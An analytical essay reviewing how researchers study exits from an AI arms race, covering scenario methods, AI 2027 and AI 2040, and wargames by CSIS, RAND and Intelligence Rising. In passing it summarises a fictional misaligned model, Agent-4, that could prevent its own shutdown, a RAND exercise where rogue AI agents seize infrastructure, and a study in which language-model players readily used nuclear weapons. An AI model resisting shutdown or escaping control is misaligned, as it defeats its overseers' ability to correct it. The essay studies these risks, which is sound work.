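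The two approaches could be combined fairly easily. The TNO model could include the possibility that denial speeds up B's own research and increases its grievances, with the strength of each effect as another uncertain quantity. Thousands of runs would then show how strong these effects have to be before denial causes more races than it prevents.

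## Mapping possible futures and working back to the decisions that separate them

A simulation can include only what its modellers can express as equations, and the TNO model left out retaliation, third countries and diplomacy. In scenario methods, which need no equations, analysts describe several possible futures and then look for the decisions that lead to one rather than another.

### Sorting combinations into futures

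General morphological analysis is the most systematic of these methods. The analyst chooses the dimensions along which the future could vary and lists the possible conditions of each. In a cross-consistency assessment, the analyst then compares the conditions two at a time and rules out every pair that could not occur together, along with any future that contains such a pair. Finally, the analyst groups the remaining futures.

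Here is an invented example for two rival states with military AI:

| Dimension | Possible conditions |
|---|---|
| Build-up | Racing; steady; agreed limits |
| Checking | None; declarations of what each side has; inspections |
| Human role in attacks | Approves each one; can stop one; none |

Three dimensions with three conditions each give 27 combinations. An analyst might strike out four pairs:

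- racing with inspections, because a state rushing to get ahead would not show its rival what it has
- racing with a human approving each attack, because each side would fear being the slower one
- agreed limits with no checking, because neither side would trust the other to comply
- agreed limits with no human role, because states worried enough to limit their arsenals would want someone able to stop an attack

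Each pair rules out three combinations. Two combinations contain two struck pairs each, so the total removed is ten and 17 futures remain. Nine have a steady build-up, four have agreed limits and four are races:

| Checking in the race | Human role in the race | What must change to reach agreed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Can stop an attack | Agree limits |
| None | Can stop an attack | Start declarations, then agree limits |
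| Declarations | None | Let humans stop attacks, then agree limits |
| None | None | Start declarations and let humans stop attacks, then agree limits |

In this example, agreeing limits is the only change that turns a race into restraint, and it works immediately in only one of the four races. In the other three, it would produce a combination that the analyst has already ruled out. Limits become possible only once declarations and a human able to stop attacks are both in place. These two measures are therefore off-ramps, even though a race can continue with both in place.

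The result depends on which pairs the analyst strikes. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without inspections, so an analyst might decide that limits can exist without checking. Restoring that pair leaves 19 futures and puts two of the four races one agreement away from restraint. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the convention, which is a reason to keep the pair struck.

### A survey that produced four futures

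*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies the method to AI that could do most human mental work. Military advantage is only one motive in its futures. The paper uses 14 dimensions, including how fast AI develops, who develops it and how strong international governance is. It reports 47 conditions across these dimensions, although it lists 46, and 15,116,544 possible combinations.

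No group of analysts could discuss that many futures, so the researchers surveyed people in AI companies, universities, risk analysis, defence and intelligence. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how severely it would affect society and security. The researchers received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. Ratings from newcomers to the field varied much more than those from experienced respondents.

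One dimension concerned race dynamics:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 13 | 37 |
| Isolation, as countries turn inward | 60 | 49 |
| Monopolisation by technology companies | 71 | 63 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |

Respondents rated an arms race the most likely of the four. Of all the conditions, only a sudden leap to superintelligence, at 88, scored higher for impact. The four likelihood ratings add up to 216, so they are not probabilities.

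Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions, averaged the two scores in each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four futures. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and AI advances slowly. "Accelerating Change" and "Shadow Intelligent Networks" feature powerful technology companies. "Emergence" is an arms race that ends in a sudden leap, and it was rated the least likely of the four but the most severe.

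None of the four futures is cooperative, so an analyst looking for a negotiated way out has nothing to work back from. Balancing Act comes closest to an exit. Its race dynamics settle down because countries have withdrawn from one another, but conflicts still break out and cyberattacks grow more complex.

Averaging the scores contributes to this. An arms race alongside strong international governance, with inspections, gets a likelihood of 55. Cooperation alongside the same governance gets only 40, although the two fit together far better. A consistency check should catch such cases, but the researchers kept 1,120 pairs, about as many as the conditions could form across dimensions, counting three extra conditions on superintelligence in the appendix. The check therefore seems to have removed little besides duplicates.

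The ratings are also out of date. In 2022, respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. In Emergence, it arrives in less than 20. Forecasts have shortened so much since 2022 that respondents would probably rate Emergence higher now.

### Five scenarios without a fixed method

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* rest more openly on judgement. The Centre, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers.

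The Centre dropped some combinations as contradictory and others because they mattered less to policymakers. For example, it left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models are not misused on a large scale, though it said these were not unlikely. It also ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without AI-driven research, because it judged that AI would not become a national security priority without it.

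This last judgement alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The judgement may be reasonable for the race the Centre had in mind, in which each government spends over $10 billion pursuing a decisive advantage. But two countries can race to build drones and autonomous weapons without such a research breakthrough, so an analyst of military AI would need to restore those combinations.

Two of the scenarios lead away from a race. In "Plateau", AI progress slows, defence analysts conclude that AI will not provide a decisive edge, and talk of an arms race fades by 2027. This exit happens without negotiation, and a new breakthrough could undo it. In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident interrupts rapid progress. The Centre's estimates of how far AI has automated research are the same in Diplomacy and "Arms Race" until 2027. In Arms Race, a state-backed training run then produces a leap. Governments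 can decide whether to back such a run, whereas they cannot rely on an accident to interrupt progress in time.

The Diplomacy scenario has two possible endings. In "Licensed Utopia", progress continues under control, while in "Unstable Pause", competition resumes and the future may come to resemble the Arms Race scenario. By the definitions used here, "Unstable Pause" is an off-ramp that did not lead to an exit.

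The Centre for Future Generations does not claim that other researchers could replicate its method, which combined structured techniques with expert opinion and project-specific rules of thumb. It accepts that people disagree about which futures are plausible. A group of 20 experts reviewed the scenarios, and the Centre added a long standoff as a second ending after reviewers objected to the first draft's assumption that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Another team could start from the same nine questions and reasonably arrive at different futures. The Centre gave no likelihoods, so readers cannot tell how realistic it considers Diplomacy.

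### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

A narrative scenario follows one future step by step. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses two scenarios about a crisis over Taiwan in 2030 to challenge the belief that nuclear weapons keep small conflicts between nuclear powers from growing.

In the first scenario, China and the United States have each rushed an AI advisory system into service before finishing its tests. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. The American system detects Chinese missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber at 07:25. The Chinese system treats American activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first, which China's leaders approve at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear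 response, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

A cap on autonomy at level five would not have prevented this war, because neither side used fully autonomous weapons and leaders authorised the attacks. Working back through the story leads to both governments' earlier decision to put unfinished systems into service for fear of falling behind. An agreement to finish testing systems before deploying them might have helped more than a rule about human approval.

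The second story supports the case for the cap. Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers during an invasion and attack an American aircraft carrier on their own. The United States bombs a Chinese naval base, and China detonates a nuclear device high above the ocean near Hawaii. A rule requiring human approval would have forbidden the drones' attack, but not the invasion.

Both stories assume an intense security dilemma from the start, so they can suggest ways to stop a crisis but do not show how the rivals could leave the race. Johnson acknowledges that the method's hypotheses cannot be proved false, that writers share the assumptions of their national security circles, and that they tend to treat new technology as magic. Even so, Johnson concludes that the scenarios support the theory that small conflicts carry an unavoidable risk of nuclear escalation. The scenarios show how such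 escalation could happen, but they are not evidence that it would, because an author can make a story follow almost any theory.

### Where AI 2027 leaves the race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a racing ending and a slowdown ending. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors were trying to predict how superhuman AI would arrive. They wrote the racing ending first and later added the slowdown as a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. The story concerns general AI, but the US and Chinese governments in it treat AI development as a military contest.

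By August 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about two months ahead of China. China fears losing and wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead can make the leader pause while the laggard races. Here the laggard wants to stop and the leader refuses, partly because American officials think an AI is unlikely to escape human control. If those officials had taken that danger more seriously, the rivals might have found an exit from the race at this point.

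The slowdown branch leaves the race later, when OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenBrain shuts it down. For this decision to lead to a safe outcome, a good deal else has to go right:

- OpenBrain has to find convincing evidence in time, although its tests of the previous model were inconclusive.
- Agent-4 must not prevent its own shutdown.
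- The United States has to stay ahead during the delay, which it does by concentrating its computing power in one project.
- Outside researchers must help OpenBrain build a safer system whose reasoning humans can read.
- China has to accept a deal that gives it resources in space in return for cooperation.

TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes the last three steps and adds that China's AI is by then superintelligent but misaligned, and weaker than America's. This exit is closer to one side's defeat than to mutual restraint, because the United States slows down only enough to make its own system safe and then negotiates from a stronger position. A committee of company leaders and government officials controls the winning AI, an outcome that Rodriguez and Cox call an irreversible concentration of power.

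The authors have since revised both the dates and the exit. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By August 2026, events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that pace, the story's September 2027 events would happen between about December 2027 and September 2028. But in November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward again, in a post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

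The revised assumptions in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) matter more for the exit. Two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and shutting down Agent-4 is no longer straightforward. A company with a one-month lead could lose it by pausing for five weeks. One company's decision to pause would then not be enough, and the government would have to slow all of them together.

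### Working backwards from a chosen end

In backcasting, the analyst starts from the future they want and works out what would have to be true just before it. They repeat this step until they reach something that somebody could do now. In the invented example, the first step back from agreed limits leads to declarations and a human who can stop attacks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, works back from an outcome it recommends, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The decade of slow, shared development before then depends on a deal that each country can verify, and verification requires AI companies to be open about what they are doing. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers that make up a trained model. In November the AI Futures Project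 proposed starting with verified disclosure of how companies allocate their computing power.

The exit has thus changed from one company shutting down a model to verified mutual restraint between states. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives this exit a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimates a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6 per cent a year, well below the 20 per cent yearly relapse rate in the earlier transition example.

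Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. Kokotajlo answers, in the interview with Axios, that people should recommend what would be good even when their audience will probably not listen. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it does not explain how the political change would come about. Backcasting can show that a deal must come before a slowdown, but not why two governments would sign one. The game theory models address that question by working out how large the shared danger must be before each side prefers restraint.

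### Counting scenarios when nobody knows the odds

Governments that want to prevent crises like Johnson's have to decide which causes to tackle first. The usual method multiplies the probability of each event by the harm it would do. But Sisson points out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Sisson wrote the proposal for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts organised by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

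As one alternative, Sisson suggests counting the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis, through technical failure or government use. If experts can think of twelve such scenarios for AI in command and control and four for AI in reconnaissance, command and control would get three times the weight. Governments could also take the severity of the harm into account, or rank systems by how close they are to military use.

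Scenario counts are easy to distort. If the experts split each reconnaissance scenario into three versions, the two kinds of system would tie. Similarly, nine of the 17 futures in the morphological example have a steady build-up only because no pair involving one was struck out. Sisson accepts that the weights are incomplete, since nobody can foresee every scenario.

Three members of the dialogue responded. Sun Chenghao preferred to start with the technologies closest to deployment while watching for others that might suddenly catch up. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warned that agreeing on priorities would not make limits verifiable, because outsiders can hardly tell which drones use AI. Xiao Qian thought building the ranking together could itself reduce misunderstanding. That benefit would not require accurate counts or agreement on the final order, and it may be the best reason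 to try.

### Do vivid stories mislead?

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but often makes it more convincing. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that scenarios about AI and war are prone to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a more detailed story to be more probable. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. A reader who finds each step believable may still think the ending is probable. Fear makes this worse, because people tend to ignore the odds of a frightening event.

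Such mistakes can influence policy. Montgomery and Nelson report that President Clinton increased biodefence spending after reading a novel with a biologically implausible premise. They also cite a finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged governments to keep weapons ready to launch at short notice, which raised the risk of accidental war. A story about losing an AI race could do similar damage if it persuaded a government to speed up. Axios reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

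Faster, Please!'s *Superintelligence soon* goes further and argues that one absurd premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario. That seems too strict, because *AI 2027* could be wrong about the pace of research and still raise a good question about whether a company would shut down its best model while a rival was catching up.

The main defence of detailed scenarios is that writing one requires stating assumptions that others can challenge. The Centre's reviewers could question the jump from arms race to war because the draft spelled it out. Readers can also check a scenario's dates against events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, reads like a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but the 2021 scenario did anticipate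 American controls on chip exports and the rise of models that reason step by step.

This record is some evidence that the authors can forecast technology and one country's policy. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast whether two rivals would negotiate a slowdown or keep to it, and no event so far has tested that part of their scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson recommend spreading attention over several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and stating the assumptions behind each. For exits, this would mean describing how an agreement fails in as much detail as how the rivals reach it.

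## What people do when they play out an AI race

In a written scenario, the writer decides what both governments do, so they reach a deal whenever the writer wants one. In a wargame, people play opposing governments and respond to one another's decisions. They can turn down a deal, break it later or never think to propose one. A tabletop exercise is looser, because the group talks through a scenario and often nobody plays the other side.

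Several research groups have run such exercises about AI. Players often looked for ways to hold back, but in most of the exercises the rival could not respond to an offer of restraint, because either nobody was playing it or the organisers had fixed its moves in advance. The results are therefore better evidence of when people want to leave a race or a crisis than of whether they could.

### How a wargame works

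Designers begin with the roles. A team might include a president, a defence minister and an intelligence chief, each with goals and a private briefing. In a two-sided game, people play both rivals. In a one-sided game, they play one government, and a facilitator tells them what the rest of the world does. A "1.5-sided" game looks two-sided to the players, but the rival follows a script.

In most games, each team knows its own forces but sees only an estimate of its rival's. Play proceeds in turns, which may each represent an hour or several years. In each turn the teams discuss their options, sometimes negotiate, and hand in their orders. An umpire works out the results from fixed rules, dice or personal judgement, and tells each team only what it could see. In the debrief after the last turn, players drop their roles and explain what they were trying to do.

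An off-ramp can appear at any of these stages, and the design can also remove it:

| Stage | How an off-ramp can appear | How players can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | A team's goals include avoiding war or saving money | The team's only goal is to win |
| Intelligence | A report shows that the rival is building less than feared | The team distrusts the report |
| Negotiation | Teams can exchange messages and agree terms | The rules allow no contact, or time runs out |
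| Orders | A team holds back and hopes the rival will too | The list of moves contains no form of restraint |
| Ruling | The umpire lets the rival see that the team held back | The umpire announces an attack that overtakes the offer |
| Debrief | Players discover that both sides would have accepted a deal | It comes too late to change the game |

Organisers can easily mistake the effects of the umpire's rulings for the players' behaviour. Suppose two teams agree to stop buying autonomous weapons, and one secretly keeps buying them. If the umpire gives inspectors a 30 per cent chance of noticing in each turn, they have about a 66 per cent chance of catching the cheat within three turns. If the umpire chooses 10 per cent instead, the chance drops to 27 per cent. The organisers might then report that verification failed, even though the umpire's choice of odds largely determined that result.

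The final turn creates another problem, because players who know the game is about to end can break an agreement without consequences, whereas real governments still have to deal with each other the following year. In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, restraint held because cheating led to a race for the rest of the game. An umpire can restore that threat by hiding the number of turns, or by rolling a die after each one to decide whether to play another.

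Players may also behave differently because they are playing a game. League and Dawson, in an essay for War on the Rocks, warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. People who give up their time to play out a crisis presumably want to act, while restraint often means waiting. A game may therefore make governments look readier to escalate than they are.

Some games let players choose how much control to give to machines. In a naval crisis game described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the writer plays China. There are too many ships and aircraft nearby for commanders to follow, and a Chinese maritime militia has already fired on an American helicopter. The Chinese commander asks to switch on an AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats. Refusing would keep a human in charge of each shot, as a cap at level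 five requires, but the fleet would react more slowly if the Americans attacked. Rivals who want a cap would do better to agree on one before a crisis, because a crisis is a bad time to give up speed.

### Experts facing a scripted rival

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports on two tabletop exercises it ran in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They acted for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a rival nuclear power. CSIS invented the countries so that the players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

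The games were also an experiment. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its armed forces and government, and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other group knew only that Purple had AI.

Purple then escalated over three rounds, whatever the players did:

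| Round | What Purple did | What each player chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began a crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures |
| 2 | Fired missiles at two Orange bases, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's forces to aim at |
| 3 | Launched mass conventional strikes on Orange and Green, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Another military response and target |

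In rounds 2 and 3, the players also rated how likely their response was to lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). The two groups did not differ significantly in these ratings or in the overall severity of the measures they chose in round 1. Nobody relied on military pressure alone in that round.

CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect the perceived risk of escalation. However, the games varied whether players knew about Purple's AI and kept the actual balance the same, so the experiment cannot show how players would have rated the risk against a rival with much better AI or none. CSIS recommends testing such cases in future.

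The sample was also small. If the 29 players split about evenly, the groups' average ratings would have to differ by about one standard deviation for a standard statistical test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be about one point on the six-point scale if individual ratings typically varied by that much. Knowing about Purple's AI could therefore have had a moderate effect on perceived nuclear risk without showing up in the results.

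The only statistically significant difference between the groups was in the conventional attacks they ordered in round 3. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and talked about preserving a way to de-escalate. Those who did not know attacked harder, reasoning that a decisive blow would persuade Purple to stop. There was a slight sign of the same pattern in round 1. The informed group chose the mildest measures, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering, ten times, compared with four times in the uninformed group. The uninformed group chose mid-level measures, which would test Purple's reactions, 23 times, compared with 14 in the informed group.

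This is some of the best experimental evidence that transparency about military AI could encourage restraint, although it comes from very few people. The conditions were also favourable, because the intelligence estimate was accurate (the organisers wrote it) and fairly reassuring. A real government would first have to decide whether to believe what its rival disclosed, and might react quite differently if it learned the rival was far ahead.

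Players in both groups looked for ways to de-escalate. The uninformed group wanted more diplomatic contact, suggested mediation by a third party, and proposed moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. The game could show that experts would offer Purple a way to back down, but Purple could not accept because the script required it to attack. The players' restraint also came partly from their briefing, which told them to limit the risk of a wider war while protecting their ally.

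CSIS argues that the results contradict the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. That goes too far, because a security dilemma requires a rival that feels less safe and reacts, and Purple could do neither. The players' comments fit the idea fairly well. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance to the region and recognised that Purple might misread it as preparation for an attack, but they decided that the information was worth the risk. With a live opponent, that decision could have started the kind of spiral that CSIS says did not appear.

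Players' choice of targets raised another possibility for arms control. Modern forces depend on a "battle network", which links sensors, communications, computers, decision-makers and weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed disrupting its decision-making to slow the crisis down and give humans time to respond. They were wary of hitting Purple's data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who did not know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons. The differences in targeting between the two groups were not statistically significant.

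CSIS proposes agreements between nuclear rivals about attacks on the parts of these networks that process information and support decisions. One reason is that a blinded opponent might fall back on an automatic retaliation system, like the "dead hand" that the Soviet Union built to launch its nuclear weapons. Such an agreement could keep a crisis from getting worse, but both sides could still expand their military AI. The players never had to decide whether to build more AI or less, so the games did not test an exit from an arms race.

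### Washington on the day after AGI

RAND's exercises come closer to simulating a race, although they leave out the rival country. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations in a series called "Day After" AGI. Each takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, usually as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asks what they recommend. In the second turn the crisis changes, generally for the worse, and they advise the president again.

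The exercises have no winner and few formal rules. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts look for the judgements that the recommendations depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. The series is therefore better evidence of why players favoured restraint than of how often they did. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes it as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is still largely speculative.

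The scenario most relevant to an arms race is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support after passing a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

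Players often recommended investing in American AI companies, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about China. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

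RAND's game theory model compares the advantage of coming first with the danger both countries share, and the players seem to have reasoned in much the same way. Those who saw a lasting advantage in getting AGI first were more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Since everyone saw the same scenario, the split probably reflected beliefs they already held. A different mix of players might have reached a different recommendation.

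The players had to judge whether the claims by China and the American company were true. They also asked for a way to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country to have it a lasting advantage. Such an assessment could encourage restraint if it found that the advantage would be brief, or strengthen the case for racing if it found that the advantage would last.

Players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage supported an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. RAND gave the scenario a 12-month deadline, which probably encouraged this. Players also favoured an aggressive American response in Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series.

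The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how quickly players can switch from favouring confrontation to favouring cooperation. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the scenario, which began in spring 2025. Hackers of unknown origin take over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

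In the first turn, the players' response depended on who was responsible for the attack. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

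This concern with attribution appeared in all four runs, although the mix of professions varied widely between groups. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The third group had 11 analysts and one official, while all 11 members of the fourth were officials. The concern is therefore less likely to have come from one profession's habits, though the scenario was designed to leave the culprit uncertain.

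Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. To avoid committing too soon, they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps could give the government time to identify the culprit before deciding whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner, but they would not end a race.

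The shift to cooperation partly reflects how RAND wrote the scenario. In the second turn, the players learn for certain that a rogue AI is to blame, which removes the main argument for attacking China. A real government might never get such a clear answer, or might get it only after retaliating. The players could also assume that China would want to cooperate, because nobody was there to say otherwise. Chinese officials facing the same attacks might suspect an American weapon and refuse to open their networks to American investigators.

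RAND has also run exercises on dangers other than a race. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiations moved too slowly to provide the international cooperation the crisis required, and that governments depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

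### When the rival can answer

In Intelligence Rising, people also play the rivals in the race. A session typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Facilitators had overseen 43 games over four years when the game's developers published their findings in 2024. Teams compete for AI powerful enough to transform society, so military advantage is only one reason to race.

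In Intelligence Rising, the companies generally ended up racing each other. They told governments that they took safety seriously, but in private they often gave it low priority. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, and the developers had grown more concerned about this over time. The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues lets a country that is behind only race or pause. Because the model leaves out military force, a wide lead could be more dangerous than it suggests, including for the leader.

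Players in Intelligence Rising could cooperate, and they did make international agreements. These agreements often came under strain, and the developers list cooperation as one of the game's main challenges. The game is more informative about exits than the CSIS and RAND exercises because a team could accept an offer, refuse it, or accept it and then cheat.

Its findings are less precise, however, because they come from what the facilitators remembered and judged important across many sessions, not from an experiment with a comparison group. "Sometimes" could mean five games or 20. War on the Rocks distinguishes games that teach from games that answer a question. Intelligence Rising does some of both, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI, so it is unsurprising that teams race. The more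 interesting results are the choices that the starting conditions did not require, such as the companies' double-dealing and the attacks by governments that were losing.

In a newer exercise, a CSIS game on 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, developers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the representatives had to decide how to respond to simulated attacks on American infrastructure.

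Unlike Purple's script, an agent can respond to what players do, but this one was trained largely on records of attacks. It may therefore imitate China's cyber operations well but not how China would respond to an offer to stop them. The representatives' choices are still interesting because, unlike most wargame players, they vote on real budgets and laws.

### Do the games disagree?

The exercises gave players very different opportunities to leave a race or a crisis:

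| Exercise | Who played the rival | Could players choose cooperation? | Could they test an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS crisis games | A script | Yes, as a diplomatic offer | No, the rival always escalated |
| Two Moonshots | Nobody | Yes, as advice to the president | No |
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | Yes, as advice to the president | No |
| Intelligence Rising | Other teams | Yes, by negotiating | Yes, and agreements came under strain |

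The results of the CSIS games and Intelligence Rising conflict most sharply. Experts in the CSIS games tried to calm a crisis, while governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes attacked to avoid losing. The games' designs could explain most of this difference. The CSIS players were told to limit the risk of a wider war, and AI helped both sides make decisions, but nobody could win by having more of it. In Intelligence Rising, the first team to deploy a powerful enough system might decide the contest permanently, so waiting was much riskier.

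The players differed as well. CSIS invited only experienced national security professionals, who may be more cautious than other people or just better at sounding cautious. To separate this from the effect of the prize, researchers would need to have the same people play both games, which nobody seems to have done.

Experts also disagree about whether AI stabilises a crisis or escalates it. At a Hoover Institution panel in October 2025, specialists on China and crisis simulation discussed how either could happen in a conflict between the United States and China. Both effects appeared in the CSIS games, where players who understood the rival's AI held back and those who did not struck harder.

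In both the CSIS and RAND exercises, people acted more forcefully when they lacked information, whether about the rival's AI or the source of a cyberattack. But the effect may depend on timing. Early in the CSIS crisis, not knowing about Purple's AI led players to seek more diplomatic contact. It led them to respond more forcefully only after Purple had launched mass strikes. If this pattern is real, the best time to exchange information is before fighting starts, when uncertainty still makes people want to talk.

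Intelligence Rising seems to suggest the opposite, because the companies communicated a good deal and some of what they said about safety was misleading. The difference is that the information in the CSIS games came from the organisers, who had no reason to deceive anyone, while in Intelligence Rising it came from teams that were trying to win. Communication therefore probably helps only to the extent that the other side can check it. None of the CSIS or RAND exercises tested this, because they had no opponent who could lie about keeping a promise.

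Denial, or holding back a rival's AI, looked most attractive in exercises where no one played the rival. In Two Moonshots, some players recommended holding back China's AI, and the exercise ended without a Chinese response. In Intelligence Rising, where every team could respond, fear of being left behind was enough to make some governments use force. The TNO simulation, like Two Moonshots, did not include any such response.

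A fair test of denial needs someone to play the country that loses its inputs, preferably someone who knows how its government thinks. CSIS says its own games should ideally include more players from outside the United States. RAND took a step towards games with live opponents in April 2026 with Breakwater, a two-player game about instability in the AI rivalry between the United States and China.

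The European exercises suggest another reason players miss off-ramps. Even when players agreed that they needed other countries' help, the crisis moved too fast for them to negotiate the terms. Shamir and colleagues recommend international arrangements that governments can activate quickly. For the attack in Robot Insurgency, these might include a channel for sharing evidence about the culprit and a list of networks that the United States and China would each isolate. The two governments would have to agree on both while still racing, before either suffered an attack that it might blame on the other.

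## Whether AI models playing states find a way out

Human wargames are expensive to repeat, and different players may produce different results. Some analysts therefore use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players. In one widely discussed 2026 study, the models readily used nuclear weapons and never offered a concession, but the game gave them nothing to gain by agreeing. In other tests, models that could set their own goals or attach conditions to a deal often showed restraint or cooperated.

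### How a simulation runs

The main attraction of using AI models as players is that they can repeat a game many times quickly. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to play dozens. Analysts can also change one sentence of a briefing and keep everything else the same, which is hard with human players because they remember the last game.

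Playing a game more times makes the result more precise. If 10 of 20 games end in war, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. With 500 of 1,000, the range narrows to 47 to 53 per cent. But that rate applies only to one model in one game. League and Dawson compare repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because every copy of a model has the same biases.

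Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, provided the starting point for much of this work. Eight fictional nations, all played by copies of the same model, interact for 14 turns of one day each. A turn has four steps:

1. A prompt tells each model which nation it leads, what that nation wants and what has happened so far. It also reports state variables, which are numbers such as GDP and military capacity.
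2. The model writes down its private reasoning and picks up to three actions from a menu of 27, which runs from trade talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. It can also send messages.
3. Each action changes the state variables by a fixed amount. For example, a military build-up adds one point to military capacity and disarmament removes one.
4. Another language model, acting as umpire, describes the consequences, and its description goes into the next prompt.

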